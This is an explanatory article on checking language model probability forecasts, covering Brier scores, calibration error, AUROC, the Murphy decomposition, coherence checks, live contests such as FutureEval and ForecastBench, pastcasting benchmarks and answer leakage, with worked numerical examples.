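# Checking language model forecasts: internal consistency and calibration against outcomes

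## What does it mean to check a forecast?

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 given in answer to a yes-or-no question about the future, such as 0.7 (a 70% chance) for whether a certain bill will become law by the end of June. The question comes with resolution rules, which define in advance what counts as yes or no. When the date arrives, someone applies the rules and records the outcome, also called the ground truth, as 1 for yes or 0 for no. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make such forecasts on request, usually by writing out some reasoning and then a percentage.

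A single forecast is hard to fault. If a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and the bill dies in committee, the forecast may still have been sound, because events with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. So a check needs many forecasts and something to compare them with. One option is to wait for the outcomes and see how well the probabilities fit them. Another is to ask the model the same question at a different point in its work, or a logically related question, and see whether its answers are consistent. This second check requires no outcomes, so it works today on a question about 2040.

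The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) ranked several AI systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. Traders already use AI forecasts, and one startup selling them has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). But many of the questions people ask will not resolve for years. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blog Astral Codex Ten asked a forecasting system whether the US rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. Its answer was 7%, with the caveat that the change might be impossible to measure because the US does not routinely count colds. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* (2026), Hanania describes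 asking a tool from the forecasting platform Metaculus whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Other questions never resolve. We cannot directly check whether electing one party hurts the economy, because we only see what happens under the party that wins, a problem discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). A good record on last month's questions is only indirect evidence of accuracy on questions that resolve much later or never. The same post reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?") than on ordinary ones.

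### Scores that need outcomes

The crudest way to check forecasts against outcomes is accuracy, which turns each probability into a yes or a no and counts how many are right. This ignores how confident the forecaster was. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.6, for which Alice forecasts 0.6 and Bob forecasts 1. Both forecasts become a yes, so both are right 60% of the time, although someone who trusted Bob's certainty and bet everything on yes would lose it all 40% of the time.

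The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, does tell them apart. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 means complete confidence in the wrong answer every time, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores exactly 0.25. To see why the squaring is useful, suppose the true chance is $p$ and the forecaster states $q$. The expected score is

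$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The forecaster cannot change $p(1-p)$, which comes from the randomness of the event. The other term is zero only when $q = p$, so the best strategy is to state one's real probability. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Alice's expected score is 0.24, and Bob's is 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40.

Calibration is a narrower matter. A forecaster is calibrated if events given 70% happen about 70% of the time, events given 20% about 20% of the time, and so on up and down the scale. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Since forecasters seldom repeat exactly the same probability often enough to count, analysts sort forecasts into bins, say 0–10%, 10–20% and upwards. They then compare the mean forecast in each bin, $\bar p_b$, with the share of its events that happened, $\bar y_b$, and average the gaps, weighting each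 bin by the number of forecasts in it, $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar p_b \rvert$$

Discrimination is the ability to rank events that happen above events that don't, whatever the actual numbers. Its standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The name comes from a plot of hits against false alarms, but the same quantity has a much plainer reading. Pick at random one event that happened and one that did not. The AUROC is the chance that the one that happened had the higher forecast, with a tie counting as half:

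$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A score of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is what coin flips would give.

All of these also apply to open-ended questions, such as "who will win the prize?", where the model names an answer and states its confidence in it. The outcome is then whether that answer was right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) defines its scores this way.

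### Six forecasts

A very small data set is enough to pull these properties apart.

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | yes | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | no | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | no | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | yes | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | no | 0.04 |

The squared errors add up to 2.10, so the Brier score is 2.10 / 6 = 0.35. This is worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% all six times would have scored. The confident miss at 0.9 accounts for more than a third of the total error.

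To compute the AUROC, we pair each of the two events that happened with each of the four that did not, which makes eight pairs. The forecast of 0.8 is higher than 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 but lower than 0.9. The forecast of 0.4 is higher than only 0.2. Four of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

The mean forecast is 0.60, but only a third of the events happened, so the forecasts are far too high on average. The ECE depends on the bins. With one bin, it is 0.27. With two bins split at 0.5, it is 0.40, because the four high forecasts average 0.75 and one of the four events happened, while the two low forecasts average 0.30 and one of the two events happened. With a separate bin for each forecast, it is 0.53. Six forecasts are too few for a useful ECE, and the choice of bins matters less with thousands, but readers still need to know the bins before comparing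 one ECE with another.

Now halve every forecast, to 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The Brier score drops from 0.35 to 0.2375. The mean forecast is now 0.30, close to the observed 0.33. The AUROC is still 0.5, and it has to be, since halving cannot change which of two forecasts is the higher. The forecasts got better by a third without the forecaster learning a thing about which events were likelier. (Halving helped because these forecasts ran too high. Had 60% of the events happened, it would have made the match worse.)

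A model's confidence can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, imagine a model with a confidence of 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, yet the answers it gives at 80% are never correct. Real models show milder versions of this. Sarfati and colleagues compared the probabilities that Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained for forecasting, writes in its answers with those a small classifier estimated from the model's internal activity. The two ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.758 and 0.756, but the written probabilities had an ECE of 0.093, about double the classifier's 0.044.

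### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score responds to calibration and discrimination together, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to take it apart:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Group the forecasts by the probability stated. In group $k$ there are $n_k$ forecasts of $p_k$, and a share $\bar y_k$ of the events happened. Over the whole set the share is $\bar y$, the base rate. Then

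$$\text{reliability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - \bar y_k)^2$$

$$\text{resolution} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar y_k - \bar y)^2$$

$$\text{uncertainty} = \bar y(1-\bar y)$$

Reliability is a confusing name because it measures error, so lower is better. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) also uses the clearer term miscalibration. Resolution measures how well the forecasts sort events into groups that turn out differently, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

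The proof starts with a single group, where the mean squared error is $\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k) + (p_k - \bar y_k)^2$, by the same algebra as for Alice and Bob. Averaging the first term over the groups gives the variance of the outcomes within groups, which equals their total variance (uncertainty) minus the variance between groups (resolution). Averaging the second term gives reliability.

Suppose a forecaster looks up the base rate and gives each of the six events a probability of one third. The reliability term is zero because events given 33% happen 33% of the time, and resolution is zero because all the forecasts are in one group. The Brier score therefore equals the uncertainty term, 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222. This is a better score than either the original six forecasts or the halved ones received, although the forecaster, while perfectly calibrated, is of no use to anyone who wants to know which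 of the six events to prepare for. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a useful forecast should score below the uncertainty term, which means its resolution should exceed its reliability term.

Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, warn of a problem with applying the split directly to forecasts like these six. When no two forecasts are equal, every group holds a single event and each group's frequency is 0 or 1, so the reliability equals the Brier score, 0.35, and the resolution equals the uncertainty, 0.222. Binning avoids this, but the split is then exact for a slightly different set of forecasts, in which each bin's mean replaces its members. With a cut at 0.5, that set scores 0.388 instead of 0.35. Prati and Johari also describe a method without bins, isotonic regression, which finds the curve that best fits the outcomes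 without ever falling as the forecast rises. For these six forecasts, the curve corrects 0.2 to 0, corrects 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 to one third, and corrects 0.8 and 0.9 to one half. The corrected forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.1944. Reliability is the original Brier score minus this error, and resolution is the uncertainty minus this error.

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | AUROC |
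|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original six | 0.1556 | 0.0278 | 0.2222 | 0.3500 | 0.5 |
| All halved | 0.0431 | 0.0278 | 0.2222 | 0.2375 | 0.5 |
| Always 50% | 0.0278 | 0 | 0.2222 | 0.2500 | 0.5 |
| Always one third | 0 | 0 | 0.2222 | 0.2222 | 0.5 |

Halving changed only the reliability term. Resolution is slightly positive even though the AUROC is 0.5, because a curve fitted to six outcomes will show some pattern. The two also measure different things. Prati and Johari point out that resolution in Murphy's version ignores direction, so a forecaster who gives 0 to everything that happens and 1 to everything that doesn't has the highest possible resolution, along with a reliability term of 1 and an AUROC of 0.

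The uncertainty term also explains why Brier scores from different question sets are hard to compare. If only 5% of the events happen, always forecasting 5% scores 0.0475, which is much better than 0.222 but reflects no more skill. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) notes that the AUROC does not have this problem, because its values for perfect and random ranking are the same at any base rate.

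Comparing forecasters is fair when they answer the same questions, but even then the ECE and the Brier score can rank them differently. Yang and colleagues scored models on 1,367 real events alongside the prices on a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. Llama-4-Scout was slightly better calibrated than the market, with an ECE of 0.060 against 0.069, but its Brier score was clearly worse, at 0.219 against 0.187.

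### Checks that need no outcomes

Internal consistency, the agreement of a model with itself, comes in two forms. Stage agreement concerns a single question. A model may produce a first answer, then written reasoning, then a final probability, and perhaps a later review, and stage agreement is the degree to which two of these point the same way. It has no one standard formula. For named answers, the natural measure is the share of questions on which both stages give the same one. For probabilities it can be a correlation across questions, or the mean absolute difference

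$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert p_i^{\text{first}} - p_i^{\text{final}} \rvert$$

If a review lowered the 0.9 in the six-forecast set to 0.6 and left the other forecasts unchanged, this difference would be 0.3 / 6 = 0.05, regardless of which events happened. Sarfati and colleagues made such a comparison on Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a larger model of the same family. They forced the model to answer immediately, with its reasoning left blank, and compared that answer with its answers after reasoning freely. On their main test set, the forced answer matched the model's most common free answer on 67% of questions.

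Coherence concerns several questions at once. Probabilities are coherent if they could all come from one probability distribution, and for related questions that imposes rules. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, test ten of them, including these, where F(P) is the forecast that P happens:

| Relation | What coherence requires |
|---|---|
| P and its opposite | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
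| P and Q are the same question reworded | F(P) = F(Q) |
| P implies Q | F(P) ≤ F(Q) |
| "And" and "or" | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) |

Paleka and colleagues use the example of a model that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the 2024 presidential election. At most one party can win, so at least one of those numbers is too high. A bettor who knows nothing about politics could exploit this by selling the model a one-dollar ticket on each party at 60 cents, collecting 1.20 dollars and paying out at most one dollar. This guaranteed gain is called an arbitrage profit, and Paleka and colleagues use a version of it to measure how incoherent a set of forecasts is. Their paper came with 3,000 checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028, and a model's answers can be graded for coherence as soon as it gives them,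 before the outcomes are known.

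## How is calibration measured against real outcomes?

### From a list of questions to a diagram

Researchers write the questions and their resolution rules before anyone forecasts. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) ask, for example, whether Nigeria's union of academic staff would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven consecutive days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. A two-week warning strike had started two days before that window opened, so a vaguer question about "a strike" would have had two defensible answers. Under the actual rules, the answer was no. They started with 1,499 questions and removed 82, some because the rules were ambiguous and some because a forecaster could have known the outcome before the question was written.

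The forecasters then answer the questions, ideally all of them and at about the same time before each one resolves. Yang and colleagues discard forecasts made in the last three hours before an event resolves, because by then the score mostly reflects which forecasters have seen the latest news. A forecaster that is free to skip questions can look well calibrated by answering only the easy ones. One model tested in *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) answered only 36.7% of the questions.

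The evaluator can wait for questions to resolve, as live contests do. The alternative is pastcasting, in which the evaluator uses questions that have already resolved and hides from the forecaster everything published after a chosen date.

Once the outcomes are known, the evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins. Here is an invented set of 500 forecasts, with 100 in each bin.

| Mean forecast in bin | Events that happened, of 100 | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) |
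|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 31 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 46 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 70% | 62 | 8 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 80 | 10 | 3.0 |

A reliability diagram plots the first column on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that the events happened less often than forecast, and a point above it means the opposite. In this set, the low forecasts are slightly too low and the high ones clearly too high, which is the usual pattern of overconfidence. Most diagrams also show how many forecasts fall in each bin, because a point based on six forecasts is weak evidence.

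The ECE is the average gap, 0.054. If every forecast equals its bin's mean, the Brier score is 0.200.

### How much of the gap is luck?

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will not see exactly 70 events out of 100 happen. The standard error of the observed frequency is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

or 4.6 percentage points. About 95% of the time the frequency will land within two standard errors, so anything from 61 to 79 events is compatible with perfect calibration. The 62 in the table is a bit low, but a calibrated forecaster would miss by that much about one time in twelve. The 80 in the top bin, more than three standard errors below 90, is much harder to put down to luck. Getting the standard error at 70% down to one point would take 2,100 forecasts in that bin alone.

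All this assumes that the events are independent, and often they aren't. The 1,367 events in Yang and colleagues' data contain 72,136 yes-no markets, and when one team wins a championship, the markets on all the other teams resolve no. Suppose the 100 forecasts at 70% fall into ten groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 between the outcomes within a group. The standard error is then 8.8 points instead of 4.6, the same as for about 27 independent forecasts.

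Chance also biases the ECE upward. The formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance errors above and below the diagonal add up instead of cancelling, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets an ECE above zero. For the 500 forecasts in the table, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.032 on average, more than half of the 0.054.

The ECE therefore depends heavily on the number of bins. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster with 1,000 forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected ECE is about 0.01 with one bin, 0.03 with ten bins and 0.10 with a hundred. Splitting a bin can never lower the ECE, which is why the ECE of the six forecasts in the previous section rose as their bins got finer.

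Coarse bins have the opposite fault of hiding real errors. Suppose half the forecasts between 60% and 70% are 62%, for events that happen 72% of the time, and the other half are 68%, for events that happen 58% of the time. Every forecast is ten points off, but the bin's mean forecast and the frequency of its events are both 65%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. No choice of bins avoids both faults, so a published ECE is most useful next to its sample size and the score that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get by chance with the same bins.

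The Brier score needs no bins, but it should be reported with an interval. Evaluators commonly use the bootstrap to compute one. They draw a new set of questions at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and compute the score again. They do this thousands of times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. If the questions come in groups, they should draw whole groups. For the invented set, the interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.22. To compare two forecasters on the same questions, the evaluator applies the same procedure to the difference between their scores on each question. This usually gives a much narrower interval, because a surprising event worsens both scores and most of that shared effect cancels in the difference.

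### Live contests

The main strength of a live contest is that models forecast events that have not happened yet. As Epoch AI points out about one such benchmark, a model's training data therefore cannot contain the outcomes.

Metaculus runs a contest of this kind called *FutureEval*, which has three parts: a leaderboard of AI models that all use the same fixed prompt, tournaments for bots built by outside developers, and a human baseline from hand-picked professional forecasters who answer a subset of the tournament questions. The main bot tournament repeats every four months. To compare bots with professionals, Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten top bots into one team forecast and does the same for ten professionals. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts.

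The score for each yes-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. Zero means that the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots averaged −0.26 in summer 2026, equivalent to giving the actual outcome 69.8% where the professionals gave it 70%. In the second quarter of 2025, the average was −20.03, equivalent to giving it 57%. The p-value for the summer gap was 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much in about 94% of such contests. This doesn't prove that the teams are equal, because the questions vary so much that the true difference could be larger. The professionals also did better individually, with four of them ahead of every bot.

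In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported parity between language models and superforecasters on its own benchmark, ForecastBench. The benchmark's market questions come from prediction platforms, and a program generates its dataset questions from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind. The main weakness, which the institute acknowledges, is that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

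Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, raises further objections in *Not So Fast*. *Not So Fast* argues that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are really dataset questions, and that nobody has examined whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly repackage market prices. The second objection is fair, because a system can get good scores and good calibration by copying a well-calibrated price. Such a system would still be useful on questions with a market, but its results there would be little evidence of how well it forecasts questions without one.

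Neither contest's headline result measures calibration directly. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score mixes calibration with discrimination, so two teams can tie even though one is better calibrated and the other is better at separating events that happen from those that don't. Placings in open tournaments are even less direct evidence of calibration. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026. But Telling the Future, a newsletter whose author works with an AI forecasting company, had earlier described recent successes of this kind as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head competition.

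### Pastcasting and leaked answers

Live contests are slow, and nobody can rerun them. If a developer changes a bot's instructions in June, they can't repeat a March contest under the same conditions because the bot's searches will now return later news. Pastcasting, which tests a model on questions whose outcomes are already known, solves both problems if the model can't see information from after the forecast date.

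Liptay and colleagues built a pastcasting benchmark, Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), from the 1,417 questions that passed their filter. The questions date from October 2025 and resolved by December. The team stored about 10,000 web pages for each question, and the forecasting systems search this fixed collection instead of the live internet. Models tested months apart can therefore use the same evidence. According to Epoch AI, a successor, BTF-3, has 1,907 questions.

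BTF-2 can detect differences in Brier score as small as 0.004, though this is close to the best case. The 95% intervals in Liptay and colleagues' published comparisons extend about 0.0045 to 0.011 on either side. With 1,417 questions, a difference of 0.004 is detectable only if the question-by-question difference between the two forecasters' squared errors has a standard deviation below roughly 0.08, which is likely only when their forecasts are very similar.

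A benchmark that can detect small differences in accuracy is also sensitive to leaked answers. The strongest single agent on BTF-2, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, has a Brier score of 0.131. If the agent had memorized the answers to 3% of the questions, and these were of average difficulty, its score would improve by about 0.004 without any improvement in forecasting. Its calibration would also look better, because memorized answers produce confident forecasts that are always correct.

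Answers can leak to a model through the documents it reads. Goel and colleagues found that the date filters of commercial search services were unreliable, so they replaced live search with 7.36 million stored news articles, in versions unaffected by later edits. They also blocked their agents from reading any file dated after the simulated day. Answers can also leak through the model's training, which document filters cannot prevent. The basic protection is to use only models whose training data ends before the questions begin. When Liptay and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, its forecasts appeared to draw on knowledge from after October 2025.

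There is less agreement on how to test for such leaks. Some evaluators have another language model read the forecaster's reasoning and flag anything the forecaster could not have known at the time. This catches a model that mentions a later event, but misses one that only gives the right answer an unusually high probability. Another approach is to ask the model what happened. Yang and colleagues did this to study memory, using 100 events from before each model's training cutoff. On economics and politics, GPT-5 was right about every event it claimed to recall. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to recognise events in every category, but nearly all of their claimed memories of weather and politics were false. So in some models, a claim to remember an event is poor evidence of a leak, and a denial may be no better as evidence that there was none. A third test compares scores on events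 just before and just after the cutoff. A sudden drop in accuracy suggests that the model remembered the earlier events, unless the later questions are harder.

A subtler risk of writing questions after the event is that they may favor forecasts that something will happen. Goel and colleagues generate theirs from news articles, which usually exist because something happened. One model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, often put probability on answers such as "no new appointment" and lost points for it. In real life "nothing happens" is often the best forecast, but it will seldom be the right answer to a question based on a report of an appointment.

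### How well calibrated are the models?

BTF-2 is one of the few sources that report calibration separately from accuracy for recent systems. Liptay and colleagues split each Brier score into what they call calibration and refinement, which correspond to the reliability and resolution terms in Murphy's decomposition.

| Agent | Brier | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
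|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

The reliability term is a mean squared gap, so its square root gives a typical gap, which is about 5 percentage points for Grok and 11 for Gemini. Grok has the best calibration of the four models but the worst Brier score, because its forecasts poorly separate events that happen from those that don't. Liptay and colleagues compare Grok to a meteorologist who ignores the radar and always forecasts London's base rate for rain. That comparison is a little harsh, because such a meteorologist would have zero resolution and Grok's is well above zero.

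The same models' calibration varied between set-ups. In a second experiment, Liptay and colleagues gave them ready-made research summaries and did not let them search. Grok's reliability term rose from 0.003 to 0.020, GPT-5.4's from 0.010 to 0.026 and Opus 4.6's from 0.005 to 0.015, while Gemini's stayed at 0.012. The cause is unclear, but a calibration figure applies to a model together with its tools and instructions, and a user who changes those should measure calibration again.

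On Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Prophet Arena, the best models of an older generation were fairly well calibrated. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok-4 had ECEs of 0.041, 0.042 and 0.043, all lower than the market's, and weaker models ranged from 0.06 to 0.2. Much of the difference between the best- and worst-calibrated models came from forecasts below 10% or above 90%, where OpenAI's o3 was almost always right. The gaps between the top three are too small to rank them. If each of the 1,367 events counted as one independent forecast, chance alone could produce an ECE of nearly 0.03 with ten bins. The models also saw current market prices before they answered, and 76% of the events were about sports.

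*FutureSim* looks much worse for the models. Goel and colleagues replayed the first three months of 2026 day by day, with 330 questions that had no list of options, so the agents had to come up with possible answers as well as probabilities. GPT-5.5 did best, and its top answer was right 25% of the time. The score is a version of the Brier score with the sign turned round:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \sum_o (p_o - y_o)^2$$

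Here $p_o$ is the probability on answer $o$, and $y_o$ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. The sum includes the right answer even if the agent never named it. An agent that makes no forecast scores 0. One that puts 0.6 on a wrong answer and 0.2 on the right one scores 1 − (0.36 + 0.64), which is also 0.

In their standard software, the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) ended below zero. The abstract of the conference version of *FutureSim* describes this result as worse calibration than a constant predictor, while the longer paper refers only to a score worse than no prediction at all. Some algebra shows how far the two agree. Multiplying out the square turns the score into

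$$\sum_o (2\,p_o y_o - p_o^2)$$

If the probabilities are calibrated, $p_o y_o$ has the same average as $p_o^2$, so the expected score is the sum of the $p_o^2$, which cannot be negative. A score reliably below zero is therefore a sign of severe miscalibration. For example, an agent that always puts 40% on a single answer has an expected score below zero only if it is right less than 20% of the time. But the score depends on both calibration and knowledge, so it cannot rank agents that score above zero by how well calibrated they are.

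The wrong answers provide more direct evidence of overconfidence. When GPT-5.5's final top answer was wrong, the model had given it a probability of at least 50% in 27.4% of cases and at least 75% in 9.1%. GLM 5.1, a much weaker forecaster, had given at least 50% to only 3.7% of its wrong answers. Goel and colleagues designed a harness (the prompts, tools and memory around a model) for forecasting, and the models that had scored below zero scored above zero with it.

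The results of Prophet Arena and *FutureSim* probably differ in large part because the tasks differ. Prophet Arena asks a model to judge a named outcome and shows it a market price, which is easier than *FutureSim*'s task of coming up with the possible outcomes and dividing 100% among them.

### Growth that suddenly stops

Tests with yes-no questions can also miss a calibration failure completely. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models to forecast quantities that grow faster and faster until something breaks the trend, such as infections in an epidemic. Each forecast consisted of five percentiles. Such forecasts are calibrated if outcomes fall below the stated 90th percentile 90% of the time, and likewise for the other percentiles.

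In one experiment, models received the rising phase of 50 simulated epidemics as plain numbers and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. In every simulation, a public-health measure eventually brought infections down. Models that scored higher on a general index of benchmark results made worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and forecast quality (−1 would be a perfectly reversed order). They detected the exponential growth and extended it further, which pushed their 90th percentiles far above the actual outcomes, while their 10th percentiles hardly moved. When the series grew in a straight line before the crash, the correlation was +0.61, so the failure requires accelerating growth as well as a crash.

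Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal in real data on COVID-19, US house prices and hyperinflation. They chose those episodes because the trend broke, so the test is somewhat unfair to anyone who forecast continued growth. Their measles data don't have this problem because they cover 1,339 outbreak seasons in US states from 1928 to 1962, not selected for how the outbreak went. In the measles data, more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse twenty weeks ahead (−0.41).

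The Brier score on a single yes-no question did not show how extreme the models' high-end forecasts were. For example, two models might forecast weekly cases in an outbreak that now has 1,000 a week, with 90th percentiles for the spring of 5,000 and 5 million. If both give a 60% chance that cases will exceed 1,000, their Brier scores on that question will be identical. Merrill and colleagues instead used the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold and so penalizes the second model for giving so much probability to millions of cases.

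Telling the models what the numbers represented helped in some cases. It turned the COVID-19 correlation positive but made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models could identify the crisis when asked. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 1980s Brazilian prices, its reasoning included the possibility that a currency reform might stop the inflation. Its forecast still followed the trend, with a median about seven million times too high.

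### Substitutes for outcomes that have not arrived

A question about 2040 has no outcome yet, so evaluators use a substitute for the outcome. Each substitute depends on an assumption.

Using the market price as a benchmark assumes that traders are well informed and that prices equal probabilities. The first assumption holds better as the event approaches. In Yang and colleagues' data, several leading models beat the market when the event was still far off, but the market overtook them as it drew near. The second assumption fails for distant dates. At 4% interest, a contract that will certainly pay one dollar in ten years is worth only about 68 cents today, unless the exchange pays interest on the money it holds. Grading against prices can also penalize a forecaster for being more accurate than the market. If the true probability is 0.6 and the market is at 0.5, a forecaster who says 0.6 is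 marked down, while one who copies the market gets a perfect grade.

Another stand-in, the median of a crowd, assumes that individual errors mostly cancel. Errors cancel only to the extent that they are independent, and language models share much of their training data. In the summer FutureEval contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the team of ten, so adding weaker bots lowered the score. Goel and colleagues ran three copies of one model that could see their joint forecast, and the copies moved towards it even though the scoring rewarded divergence. Averaging can also improve accuracy without improving calibration. On the 1,367 BTF-2 questions that all four agents answered, their mean forecast had a better Brier score than Opus 4.6 alone (0.125 against 0.130) but a slightly worse reliability term (0.007 against 0.005).

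Reciprocal scoring, which needs neither a market nor an outcome, splits forecasters into two groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median. If group B's median for some catastrophe is 3%, a member of group A who predicted 4% does better than one who predicted 10%. The reasoning is that if the other group is trying to be accurate, a forecaster's best guess at its median is their own honest estimate. This gives people a reason to think hard about a question that won't resolve in their lifetime. But it assumes that the two groups have no shared bias and no easier way to guess each other's answers. Two groups made of copies of the same language model could predict each other almost perfectly and both be wrong, in which case the score would measure only the model's internal consistency.

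The last substitute is a forecaster's record on short-range questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* used this approach with 169 people who had forecast long-term risks in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved, and superforecasters and subject experts had done about equally well on them. This record therefore gives no reason to trust one group over the other on the unresolved questions.

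### Does skill on ordinary questions carry over?

Using a short-range record in this way assumes that whoever forecasts best over weeks will also forecast best over years. That assumption failed in the measles series, where the order of the models reversed between two weeks and twenty. ForecastBench has not yet settled the matter because its resolved questions lean towards the shortest horizons, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out. There is some encouraging evidence for people. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell apart events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. However, the study tested humans rather than language models, and 300 days is much shorter than the horizon of a forecast for 2040.

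Conditional questions can be scored only if the condition comes true, so 1,000 questions whose conditions each have a 20% chance yield about 200 scores. AI forecasters' weak results on such questions are more than a year old. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that they expected gradual improvement instead of a sudden jump, and that AI was probably still behind the top superforecasters. For questions about cause and effect, they are experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. An evaluator can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see how often each choice leads to each outcome. This is a clean test, but applying its results to elections or epidemics requires assuming that they carry over.

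A good general forecasting record may not carry over to forecasts about AI itself. According to the same post, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which it then did. Some experts see no special failing here because AI capabilities tend to rise together, so dozens of misses may amount to one piece of bad luck. Others think that the usual method, starting from historical base rates and adjusting a little, works badly in this field. We can't tell which view is right from the outcomes so far, because if the misses share one cause, they are closer to a single observation than to dozens.

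## How can the stages of one forecast be checked against each other?

A model usually reads some news articles and writes a few hundred words of reasoning before it gives a forecast such as "70%". Its developer may also run it several times or ask it to review its own answer. An evaluator can interrupt, repeat or alter any of these stages and see whether the forecast changes.

| Comparison | What to compute | What agreement would suggest |
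|---|---|---|
| Answer forced before reasoning, and answer after it | Share of questions with the same answer; rank correlation of the two confidences | The prompt largely settled the answer, and reasoning changed little |
| Written reasoning and final probability | How far each moves when the evaluator changes the evidence | The text reflects what drives the forecast |
| Repeated samples | Share giving the most common answer, or the standard deviation of the probabilities | Random variation in sampling has little effect |
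| Written probability and internal activity | Rank correlation of the two across questions | The written number reflects information inside the model |
| Full reasoning and a restart partway through | Share of restarts that reach the original answer | The answer does not hang on the last steps |
| First and final probability | Mean absolute difference | Reasoning moved the forecast little |
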